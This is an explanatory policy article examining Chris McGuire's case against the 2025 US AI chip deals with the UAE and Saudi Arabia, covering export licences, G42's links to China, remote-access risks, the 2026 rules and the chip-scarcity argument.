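# Chris McGuire's case against the 2025 AI chip deals with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

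## Who Chris McGuire is and what the Gulf chip deals allowed

Chris McGuire, an American technology policy specialist who worked on chip export controls in the Biden White House, opposes large sales of advanced American AI chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE). He argues that the sales give China indirect access to American technology and reduce the supply of chips in the United States, which already has too few. He also argues that they will lead to the world's largest data centres being built in the UAE.

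The sales date back to May 2025, when President Donald Trump toured the Gulf and American companies announced AI projects with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Much of what the governments announced that month had no practical effect until the US Commerce Department licensed shipments that autumn. McGuire's public criticism came in July 2026, when the administration stopped requiring licences for the UAE's main buyers.

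### McGuire's career

McGuire, who now works at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, spent more than a decade as a career official, according to his profile there, *Chris McGuire*. He started in nuclear arms control at the State Department. He moved to emerging technology because he had come to see nuclear weapons as the last century's contest, he said in *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, an autumn 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. From 2022 to 2024 he was deputy senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign and defence policy staff, where he coordinated policy on AI, semiconductors and technology competition with China.

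In its profile of McGuire, his employer credits him with crafting and implementing all of the Biden administration's semiconductor export controls. But McGuire told ChinaTalk that he and some colleagues had tried and failed to close certain loopholes because either American companies or allies objected.

He went back to the State Department for the first months of Trump's second term. Freifeld, reporting for Reuters in October 2025, wrote that he had served there "until this summer", without giving a month. So he was very probably still a government employee when Trump announced the Gulf deals in mid-May, which would have been reason enough not to comment on them publicly. The Council on Foreign Relations announced his appointment on 24 November in *CFR Welcomes Chris McGuire as Senior Fellow for China and Emerging Technologies* (2025). The Commerce Department had just approved chip sales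 to an Emirati company and a Saudi one.

### What he has said about the Gulf

Searches by name found no 2025 op-ed by McGuire on the Gulf deals, and no statement from any date on Saudi Arabia's chips or the November 2025 approvals. In interviews that autumn, he discussed chips at length and stated most of the premises of his later argument about the UAE.

The ChinaTalk interview was about whether Huawei, the Chinese technology company, could catch up with Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the leading AI chips. It did not cover the Gulf. McGuire said that the United States should keep the largest possible lead over China in AI, and that its advantage lay in computing power, where he estimated it had well over half the world's total. He said that the United States could immediately cut off Chinese customers' access to American cloud services in a conflict, whereas China would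 keep any chips it had bought and could divide them between military and commercial work as it liked. He left open whether allowing cloud access was a good idea.

In an interview on 30 October 2025, McGuire discussed the GAIN AI Act, a Senate proposal to give American buyers first refusal on controlled chips before any went to China. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025), a summary of the interview, describes a provision that would have exempted certified American companies from licensing when they shipped chips to countries other than China. To qualify, they had to keep at least half of their computing capacity in the United States. The provision was meant to unblock data centre projects in the Middle East that were waiting for licences. In the summary, McGuire defends priority for American buyers as logical when chips are scarce, but he does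 not assess the Middle Eastern projects.

He came closest to the question in a late 2025 podcast from the Council on Foreign Relations, *The U.S.-China Chip War, With Chris McGuire*. He wanted as much of the new AI infrastructure as possible to be in the United States, and named Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom as partners that could host some of the rest. He didn't name any Gulf state, but he added that there were many other partners, so the omission doesn't show much.

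McGuire's direct statements about the UAE date from 10 July 2026. That day the Commerce Department published the July 2026 UAE rule, which let the Emirati government and approved companies buy advanced AI chips without a licence. Eastland and King's Bloomberg report, *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales*, quotes a post on X in which McGuire warned of "enormous national security risks" and called the UAE a future "backdoor for China". He then wrote, "Most importantly, it will exacerbate the already extreme supply shortage for AI chips". In this post he ranked the shortage above the China risk, though news coverage tends to lead with the latter.

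MENA Startup Digest's *US Scraps AI Chip Export Curbs for UAE, Supercharging G42’s Gigawatt-Scale Ambitions* quotes McGuire as writing that the change would put "the largest data centres in the world" in the UAE instead of the United States. He also called the UAE the first real competitor to the United States and its hyperscalers (operators of very large cloud data centres, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google), according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026).

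All of these posts attack the 2026 rule, which has no cap on quantities, whereas the 2025 approvals had caps and required licences. But Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department itself linked the rule to the partnership the US and the UAE agreed in May 2025, so it is fair to read the posts as criticism of where the UAE deal was heading. The posts discuss only the UAE, so extending their criticism to Saudi Arabia requires a further inference.

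In November 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations listed more than a dozen media appearances by McGuire, with titles about Nvidia, chip smuggling and US relations with China.

### Chips, compute and licences

An advanced AI chip is a processor for training or running large AI models that is powerful enough to fall under US export controls. Examples include Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, and its much stronger GB300. Training a model means building it from data, and running it means having it answer queries. McGuire stressed in the late 2025 podcast that running models, like training them, now takes large numbers of chips.

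Compute is the computing power that the chips supply. McGuire's explanation of it is a multiplication:

compute = number of chips × performance of each chip

Because chips differ so much in performance, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. McGuire told ChinaTalk that Nvidia's best chip in autumn 2025 was about four times as powerful as the H100, so 10,000 of the newer chips would equal about 40,000 H100-equivalents. The unit is rough because it usually reflects processing performance but not memory bandwidth (how fast a chip can move data in and out of its memory), which McGuire agreed was also important.

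An export licence is permission from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to ship a controlled item to a given buyer. American licensing rules cover these chips even though factories in Taiwan make most of them, because Washington claims authority over products made abroad with American technology. McGuire wrote in a history of this power for the Council on Foreign Relations that the first Trump administration used it to cut Huawei off from Taiwanese production, and that the Biden administration then extended it to whole classes of chips bound for anyone in China.

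Buyers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia needed licences too, so a contract with Nvidia or a joint statement by governments was not enough to allow chips to be shipped. The department could refuse a licence, limit the quantity of chips or attach conditions.

### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that limited how much computing power most countries could buy. The rule would still have allowed large chip exports to the Gulf. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calculated that a foreign company that met strict security standards could have bought up to 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027, probably in chips about one generation behind the frontier. Each trusted American company could also have put up to 7 percent of its total compute in any one of many eligible foreign countries, including the Gulf states. For the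 largest companies, that share would probably have exceeded 320,000 H100-equivalents. Comparisons of the Trump deals with Biden's policy should use these amounts as the baseline.

Companies were due to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and that BIS would not enforce it in the meantime. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, the administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. In October, Reuters still described the formal rescission as planned.

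After the US dropped the rule, Gulf companies still needed licences under the older requirement, but they lost the formula that could have qualified them for a known quantity of chips. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reported in October 2025 that the UAE, as a result, had to negotiate harder than before to reassure China hawks in Washington. It had few improvements left to offer because its security procedures already met industry standards.

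### What the governments and companies announced in May 2025

Trump and the Emirati president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, announced plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May. According to Commerce Department (2025), the finished campus would draw 5 gigawatts of electrical power and be the largest AI campus outside the United States. Construction was to begin with 1 gigawatt. Large American cloud companies would use the site, and G42 would lead a consortium with American partners to build AI infrastructure in the UAE, the United States and elsewhere. Alongside the plan, the two governments set up a framework called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership.

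The first project under that framework was Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt data centre that brings together G42, OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The Emirati ambassador in Washington said the partners planned 200 megawatts, a fifth of the total, for 2026 (Al Otaiba, 2025, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*).

G42 is an AI holding company founded in 2018. Lim (2024) identifies Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, as its chairman and controlling shareholder. Microsoft bought a stake for about $1.5 billion in 2024 and took a seat on the board. "State-linked" is a safer description of G42 than "state-owned", which press accounts sometimes use, because a senior official from the ruling family controls it. The ownership may change, because the July 2026 UAE rule gives G42 270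 days to become an American company if it wants to keep its licence-free access.

The best-known figure from May 2025, 500,000 chips a year, comes from press reports of a preliminary agreement. AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states, describes a plan for the UAE to import that many of Nvidia's most advanced chips annually, starting in 2025. According to a July 2026 article in MENA Startup Digest, one-fifth was to go directly to G42, which would mean 100,000 chips a year for G42 and 400,000 for other operators in the country. The article also describes the partnership as having already allowed the UAE to import the full quantity, but each shipment still needed a licence.

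Saudi Arabia's plans centred on Humain, an AI company that the kingdom launched just before Trump arrived. The Public Investment Fund, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund, owns Humain, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it. The Decoder's *Saudi Arabia founds AI company "Humain"* reports that the company intends to build data centres and develop Arabic-language models. Humain announced deals with Nvidia, rival chipmaker AMD and Amazon's cloud business, and its first order was for 18,000 chips. These commercial agreements depended on licences, as the Emirati plans did.

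### What the Commerce Department licensed

There was little movement for months. Just Security's August 2026 article *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* names licensing delays as a main obstacle to the Gulf's plans. For a time, it seemed that G42 might get no chips directly. Middle East Eye, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the Commerce Department did not intend to approve any for the company.

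American operators in the UAE were the first to get licences. Zuhair's *Forget China — NVIDIA’s AI Chips Are Now Heading to the UAE*, citing the Financial Times, reports that the Trump administration gave Microsoft a licence in autumn 2025 to send Nvidia chips to the country. As an American company, Microsoft is subject to American law wherever its data centres are, whereas selling to G42 or Humain meant transferring the chips to a foreign owner.

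The department took that step in November. Saudi Arabia's foreign minister and the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had signed a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership, which the two governments said covered the supply of advanced semiconductors. AGSI treats much of the diplomatic language around the Saudi visit as agreement to agree, but singles out the chip authorisations as concrete. The Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Because the limit is on equivalent computing power, a company could buy more chips if it chose weaker ones.

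An allowance of 35,000 chips was nearly double Humain's first order and about a third of G42's reported share of 100,000 chips a year, if G42's were chips of similar strength. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, but outsiders have little basis for judging how strict these are, because Hawkins's sources for the Bloomberg article *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain* declined to describe the specific security conditions. Both companies needed a new licence for anything beyond the 35,000. The July 2026 UAE rule lifted that requirement for G42 but not for Humain, which is a Saudi company.

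## Whether China could get the chips or use them remotely

There is no public evidence that chips licensed for G42, Humain or American operators in the Gulf have ended up in China, but the record is short. The larger worry is that a Chinese company could rent computing power in Abu Dhabi over the internet. The United States had no dedicated control on such access until November 2026.

### What McGuire alleges

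American technology could reach China through the Gulf in several ways. Someone could divert chips, physically transferring them to a buyer barred from having them. Chinese customers could use chips in the Gulf remotely. People could also leak technical know-how or a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, which are enough to run a copy. An operator can end remote access by closing an account, but nobody can recall leaked weights, and diverted chips keep working for years.

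McGuire doesn't specify a route in his July 2026 "backdoor" post, but he predicts that the country will rank among the world's "most important AI compute hubs". The post is more naturally read as being about remote access, since a compute hub makes money by renting out computing power. The quoted words don't suggest model theft. Eastland and King explain, in their own words, that security concerns cover both physical diversion of chips and their use through the cloud.

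McGuire argued earlier that Washington could cut off Chinese cloud customers in a conflict, which makes China renting chips less dangerous than China owning them. This complicates his argument, but only if an American company runs the data centre. If G42 owns the chips, Washington would have to persuade or threaten an Emirati company into closing the accounts.

The quoted posts give McGuire's conclusion without much of the reasoning behind it. Other critics of the deals supply most of an argument, which has three premises:

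1. G42 and the Emirati state have close ties to China.
2. The safeguards depend on the cooperation of G42 and the Emirati state.
3. American officials could not detect or punish a breach in time.

The argument depends on all of these points. For example, ties to China would matter much less if American inspectors could check who was using the chips.

### G42's record with China

The most serious allegation against G42 predates the current deals. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025), US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that G42 had allegedly given Huawei technology that China's military later used to extend the range of its air-to-air missiles. If true, G42 gave Huawei know-how rather than chips, but this is still the closest thing to a precedent for what the critics fear.

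G42 has since tried to cut its Chinese ties. *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cites G42 representatives who said the company had scrapped $1.7 billion to $2 billion of Chinese hardware, including Huawei's. One of them admitted that a sizable part of it had already lost much of its value. Microsoft officials said their staff had seen workers strip out and discard Huawei equipment. Their account is better evidence than G42's word alone, although Microsoft, as an investor in G42, also wanted Washington to trust the company.

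G42 also said that it had sold its stakes in ByteDance, xFusion and Honor in November 2023. The sale helped make Microsoft's investment in G42 possible in April 2024, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*. Microsoft and G42 backed the investment with a binding agreement that gave the American and Emirati governments security assurances.

G42's sale of its Chinese holdings is weaker evidence than the scrapped equipment. *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy* (Adamson, 2025) cites a July 2024 Bloomberg report that the holdings had gone to Lunate, a new Abu Dhabi investment company. Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, also oversees Lunate. The transfer undercuts the claim that the UAE's leadership has given up its interests in Chinese technology. It matters little for chip access, because a passive stake in ByteDance doesn't give ByteDance access to G42's data centres.

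CSIS also found a possible link between Huawei and the data centres themselves. As of 2021, the Emirati state telecoms company e& owned 40 percent of Khazna, which develops Microsoft's AI data centres in the UAE, and G42 owned the rest. In February 2024, e& signed an agreement with Huawei to make its networks, including data centres, more energy-efficient. The researchers could not tell from public statements whether Huawei's work would affect American-run data centres. They also thought it odd that Beijing had not complained publicly about G42 discarding Huawei equipment, since it had retaliated against similar moves elsewhere. They suggested China and the UAE might have a quiet understanding, though Beijing's silence is weak evidence of one.

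The Emirati government doesn't claim to have broken with China in general. One senior official told the CSIS researchers that decoupling was necessary "in that isolated part of our economy" that deals with sensitive American technology. In February 2025, 140 senior officials visited China to discuss investment, including in emerging technologies, according to Adamson. Saudi Arabia has similar links. The venture capital arm of Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, joined a $400 million funding round for the Chinese AI company Zhipu in 2024, and Huawei's cloud business was helping the government build a data platform, Lawfare reports.

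So the first premise is sound for both states. The public evidence on G42 itself is mostly about its past, though its chairman still has Chinese interests elsewhere. According to a news report reposted by MEXC, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, told Congress that G42 had severed its Chinese ties "to the best of his knowledge" and that the government had done thorough due diligence.

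### Who runs the safeguards

The Commerce Department didn't publish the "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for its November 2025 approvals. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, asked the department's Bureau of Industry and Security to clarify them. G42 said its chips would come under its Regulated Technology Environment, a compliance system it had built itself and the Commerce Department had approved, according to Inc. Arabia's *The UAE's G42 Receives US Approval for Advanced Artificial Intelligence Chip Exports*.

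In 2024, G42 screened customers, workers and visitors and barred Chinese nationals from working in its data centres, according to Semafor's *How the UAE got the US to bless its AI ambitions*. It also hired US defence contractors to look for weaknesses and monitored how much computing power customers used, because a sudden change might mean one was training a large model. This monitoring deals directly with remote access, but G42 does it itself.

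Outside visitors have been able to check only some of this. The CSIS researchers toured a G42 data centre in late 2024, on a trip the Emirati embassy helped arrange. G42 and Microsoft told them that its security matched typical American commercial standards, and they found no evidence to the contrary. But they doubted that commercial standards would be enough against state-sponsored attackers in either country. The Foundation for American Innovation account comes from a December 2025 trip that the embassy sponsored. Its author, who favours chip controls on China, had "no illusions" about the reason for the invitation. Visitors on a guided tour can confirm that a building has guards and that Huawei's equipment has gone, but they can't establish who will be logging in a year later.

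In February 2026, G42 announced something closer to independent verification. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*, by Combs, reports that Helberg told a congressional committee the company had agreed to cryptographic tracking and checks on end users. It would also build a "common operating picture", a shared view of its chip clusters that would let American officials confirm that nobody was misusing them. This would weaken the second premise considerably, because Washington would no longer have to rely on G42's reports.

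But the scheme was voluntary, and G42 had announced only its "intent to develop and implement" it. By April, the State Department was describing the Regulated Technology Environment as operational, while G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" the common operating picture, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). Three months later, the Commerce Department gave G42 licence-free access, and the published rule did not make the common operating picture a condition.

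### Counting racks and checking users

David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser in 2025, argued that inspectors could check for diversion by visiting a data centre and counting the advanced chips, because they sit in server racks about as tall as a garden shed and heavier than a car. He was largely right about big, known sites. An inspector would notice if many chips were missing from a campus that was supposed to hold tens of thousands, provided that the inspector had access and could tell working chips from decoys.

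Location verification would do some of this work without a visit. A trusted server sends a chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of it, so a chip that replies that quickly to a server in Abu Dhabi can't be in China. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have some form of location verification and exporters to report signs of diversion.

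Neither method addresses remote access. A rack in Abu Dhabi passes the count, and its chips pass the timing test, whether the customer is an Emirati hospital or a Chinese AI company. Checking users requires customer records, ownership searches and usage logs, and the operator holds most of those. ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal* argues for safeguards against the diversion of both the chips and their computing power, but accepts that a good enough agreement could put many data centres in the Middle East.

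American officials have limited capacity to do the checking themselves. BIS has at least one export control officer in the UAE, but its chief acknowledged that enforcement was understaffed, according to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department’s National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026). The American Security Project notes that the Commerce Department asked Congress to raise the bureau's budget from $171 million to $303 million for fiscal year 2026.

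Defenders of the deals have a good argument that the threat of punishment would deter G42 from helping China. G42 wants to build data centres for many years, and for now it can get enough advanced chips only from American companies. If it were caught helping China, it could lose all its future supply for the sake of one customer. But the threat works only if Washington would really stop the shipments. Just Security expects the July 2026 rule to increase the UAE's influence over American AI policy. As American companies come to depend on Emirati sites, cutting off G42 would also do more harm to the United States.

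### Megaspeed and the record in the Gulf

The leading example of suspected evasion through a third country is Megaspeed, a Singapore company. US officials suspect it of passing Nvidia chips to China, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

Commerce Department officials were already finalising a rule on remote access, which The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested could help them answer their critics. The Information also reported that Jensen Huang's ties to Alice Huang had enabled more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China. Nvidia reinstated him within two weeks. PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that he told a Senate hearing on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. Newsweek's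 *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that he said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company.

If the suspicions about Megaspeed are correct, a buyer in a friendly country can acquire restricted chips for Chinese users without the seller or the US government stopping it. BIS was not enforcing its chip licence requirement for sales to Singapore, so no official had to approve each sale in advance. Since July 2026, no official has had to approve each sale to G42 in advance either.

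G42 is a prominent company that American officials have been watching since at least 2022. If it were caught helping China get or use the chips, it could embarrass the UAE and lose years of future chip orders. An obscure intermediary has far less at stake, so Megaspeed shows that the route is plausible but isn't evidence about how G42 or Humain behaves.

Chinese companies value remote access. Moonshot, one of China's leading AI developers, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

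An unnamed source told Reuters in early 2025 that organised smugglers had sent AI chips to China from several countries, including the UAE. That claim predates the Trump deals, and no published case traces chips from the licensed projects in the UAE or Saudi Arabia to China. The UAE's ambassador said the first chips under the May 2025 agreement arrived only in May 2026, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. Seven months is very little time for a breach to happen, be discovered and become public.

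### What the July 2026 rule changed

McGuire's "backdoor" warning implies that the July 2026 UAE rule made it easier for China to access the chips. The rule partly supports him. BIS could use each licence to restrict who used the chips, and when the government exempted G42 from licensing, it gave up its most direct way to add new conditions to each purchase.

The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) applies the exemption only if the final recipient and "all end users" are approved organisations. Under the rule, Emirati companies that are not on the list still need a licence, and approval doesn't override separate controls based on who the buyer is and how it will use the chips. A Chinese company can't avoid the rule by opening an office in Dubai, because BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*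 (2026) confirms that companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China need a licence wherever they are.

All of this clearly covers selling chips to a Chinese company, but it is less clear whether it covers renting them to one. It is unclear under the July rule whether a customer who uses G42's chips over the internet is an "end user". If such customers don't count, the requirement for approved end users doesn't restrict them. So the rule didn't remove every limit on Chinese access, but it left no clear limit on remote access.

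### How far the November 2026 rule closes the gap

Four months later, the Commerce Department issued a rule that it said was meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get round its chip restrictions (BIS, 2026). The rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

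The new requirement applies to G42 despite its licence-free status, because BIS put it in part 744 of the export regulations and, under the July rule, approval doesn't override part 744. The requirement also covers later changes of use, so G42 couldn't buy chips for Emirati customers and then switch them to Chinese customers without a licence. Data centres that already supply Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster says BIS made "contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal.

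"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit values, so it scores about 16,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

That would be fewer than 200 GB300s if each is about four times as powerful, or roughly half a percent of G42's November 2025 allowance. It is less than 1 percent of the 100,000 H100s that the American company xAI was buying for its Colossus supercomputer in 2024, according to CSIS. A Chinese company could run models or train small ones below the threshold, but it couldn't train a leading model from scratch in any reasonable time. Networked data centres count as one, which makes it harder to split a large job between them, but unconnected sites each have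 their own threshold.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) still leaves some gaps. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. It requires exporters and data centres to investigate whether customers have direct or indirect Chinese owners, but a front company with well-hidden owners might pass the check. The rule imposes new licence requirements on chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. It doesn't add the UAE to that group, so G42 keeps its licence-free access unless it serves Chinese customers above the threshold.

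Elizabeth Dent, a former US defence official who studies the Gulf, calls the rule the most serious attempt so far to close these loopholes. In The Washington Institute's *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, she argues that the rule still leaves the Gulf exposed, because China could gain access through a contractor, a cloud customer or connected hardware and software, with or without the Gulf partner's knowledge. She wants independent verification of G42's operations, ownership and partnerships, and she wants Saudi Arabia to show it can protect its data centres while working with both American and Chinese companies.

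Her argument is stronger than the claim that G42 is secretly loyal to China, because it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. It also points to the weakness in the November rule, which requires a licence for large-scale Chinese use of Gulf chips but gives American officials no direct way to see who is using them.

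## Whether the deals move computing power out of the United States

So far, the deals have moved very little computing power to the Gulf. In November 2025 the Commerce Department licensed G42 to buy enough chips to fill about 2 percent of the planned Abu Dhabi campus, and Iranian strikes have since made the region a riskier place to build. In posts in July 2026, McGuire said he expected that once the department stopped limiting quantities, American companies would lose chips they needed, "slowing the US AI buildout", and the world's largest data centres would be built in the UAE.

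Either could happen without the other. G42 could outbid American companies for chips and spread them over many medium-sized sites, or an American company could build the world's largest data centre in Abu Dhabi for its own use.

### Location, ownership and use

People use "offshoring" for changes in a data centre's location, its ownership or its customers, any of which can change without the others. The host government can cut off a data centre's electricity and has to defend it from attack. The customers get the computing power, but the owner and operator decide who gets an account, and they are the ones Washington would have to compel in a crisis.

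Microsoft, an American company, runs its own data centres in the UAE. The cloud unit of G42, an Emirati company, had a 10-megawatt data centre in Texas and a 70-megawatt campus in upstate New York, according to Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025), in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. G42 is paying for the buildings of Stargate UAE, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data centre, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025). The U.S. Department of Commerce's announcement of the wider campus, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), reserved the campus's computing power for American hyperscalers and "approved cloud service providers".

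McGuire said in July 2026 that he supports trusted American hyperscalers building in the UAE but opposes Emirati companies or the Emirati state doing so. The July rule also cleared eight American companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, to buy chips for the UAE without a licence, and he does not object to that part if he trusts them. He objects to who owns the data centres more than to where they are, even though his posts contrast data centres "in the UAE" with data centres in the United States. It is unclear whether he would object to Stargate UAE, which has an Emirati landlord and American operators.

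Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Sam Winter-Levy, researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, make a broader argument than McGuire's. In *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (2025), they also object to American companies moving their largest operations to the Gulf. They expect a "race to the bottom" in which, once one developer uses cheap Gulf energy and capital, its competitors feel they have to follow. They would let American companies build some data centres there with local partners, but not the largest and most sophisticated ones. They would give Emirati companies only enough chips to train models a generation behind the best. If American companies need foreign electricity, they say, Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway have plenty and are more reliable allies.

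Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would oppose, for example, a gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that Microsoft owned and ran. McGuire would apparently accept it, though he said in 2025 that he wanted as much new AI infrastructure as possible in the United States.

### The scarcity premise

McGuire's other claim assumes that advanced chips are scarce, so each one sold to G42 is one fewer for an American buyer. Senate Democrats had already made this argument in May 2025, when they said the Gulf deals would deprive American developers of chips and "slow the US AI buildout", according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. McGuire had also applied it to China. In February 2026, The National (2026) quoted him citing "US shortages of AI compute" as a reason not to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to Chinese companies.

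The premise holds when chips are the bottleneck. An AI data centre needs chips, a building with electricity, and money, and whichever is scarcest sets the limit:

new American compute = the smallest of what the available chips, powered buildings and capital would each allow

ChinaTalk's May 2025 article on the deals asked what would otherwise have happened to the chips and whether American companies would have been unable to deploy them. Suppose American companies could buy 5 million chips in a year and had powered data center space for 6 million. If 100,000 of the chips went to G42 instead, American companies would install 100,000 fewer. If they had space for only 4 million, they would install 4 million that year with or without the sale to G42.

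In 2025, officials denied that there was a shortage. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that July that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years, according to CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*. But by July 2026, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, was warning that the shortage had no immediate solution, Il Foglio reported.

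But there is good evidence that American companies lack places to put chips. According to Uko's *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (2026), the two companies were looking for small data centres of 20 to 30 megawatts because their gigawatt projects were running late. Electricity is a large part of the problem. Institute for Progress' *Special Compute Zones* notes that the largest maker of gas turbines has reportedly sold out beyond 2030, and that permits for power plants and transmission lines can take years. Developers have responded by planning their own power stations, with 177 gigawatts of gas capacity proposed at American data centres, according to Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026). Most Americans also oppose AI data centres in their area, with 71 percent against them in a March 2026 Gallup poll cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*.

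Capital seems to be the least limiting of the three constraints. Industry research in August 2026 found that investment was still accelerating while power, staffing and local opposition held projects back, according to Vincent (2026), in *Reports*. But AI developers still want Gulf money. Funds in the region were discussing joining an OpenAI financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*.

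Both chips and powered buildings were scarce in 2026, probably for different companies at different times. This supports a weak version of McGuire's premise, that a chip sold to G42 is usually a loss to the United States, because with so many American buyers, at least one usually has the space and power to run it. Operators without spare power can also replace old chips with new ones that do more work per watt, although many older buildings lack the liquid cooling that the newest systems need. The strong version, that every exported chip slows American construction, is probably false.

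### What the GAIN AI Act would have done

McGuire's defense of the GAIN AI Act, a 2025 Senate proposal, helps show what he wants done about scarcity. He also signed a letter that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation promoted by arguing that the country should "sell the chips to U.S. labs first".

The GAIN AI Act's right of first refusal would have required a chipmaker seeking a licence to sell to a "country of concern" to offer the chips to American buyers first and show that it wasn't offering the foreign buyer a better price, according to Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports*. Fedasiuk (2025) explains in *The White House Risks Squandering Its Own AI Leadership* that these countries were China and 24 others that Washington classes as sponsors of terrorism or has placed under an arms embargo. The UAE and Saudi Arabia are in neither category, so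 an American company couldn't have used the bill to claim chips meant for G42. When McGuire cited the shortage against the UAE in July 2026, he applied the principle of putting American buyers first to a country the bill didn't cover.

The bill's licence exemption for "trusted United States persons" fits his position better. To qualify, American companies would have had to keep most of their computing power in the United States, secure their data centres, limit ownership by entities from countries of concern to 10 percent, and submit to annual audits. G42 would still have needed a licence.

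The GAIN AI Act would have kept American companies in charge and most of their computing power in the United States, but it would still have let them put a lot of it abroad. A company with 1 million H100-equivalents in the United States could have put nearly another million in a single foreign country, far more than under the AI Diffusion Rule's 7 percent limit.

Critics said the GAIN AI Act would do harm even if its aims were reasonable. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argues that foreign buyers would negotiate differently if they knew an American company could take the chips at the last minute. That objection applies to sales to China, where McGuire would welcome fewer buyers. It would matter more if Congress extended the rule to friendly countries.

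### How much computing power is at stake

The reported quota of 500,000 chips a year would have been a large transfer. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, put one of Nvidia's GB200 chips at about 2.5 H100s, which gives:

500,000 × 2.5 = 1,250,000 H100-equivalents a year

G42's one-fifth share comes to 250,000 a year by the same conversion. The table compares these amounts with what G42 has been able to buy under licence and with Biden's ceiling.

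| | Chips | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UAE's reported quota, per year | 500,000 | 1,250,000 |
| G42's fifth of the quota, per year | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| G42's November 2025 licence, in total | 35,000 | 87,500 |
| AI Diffusion Rule ceiling for one foreign company, in total by 2027 | | 320,000 |

Even with a minority share of the chips, G42 would have passed the Biden ceiling in about 15 months at 250,000 chips a year. Within two years it would also have passed 400,000, the level at which Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought Gulf companies would be on track to build frontier data centres.

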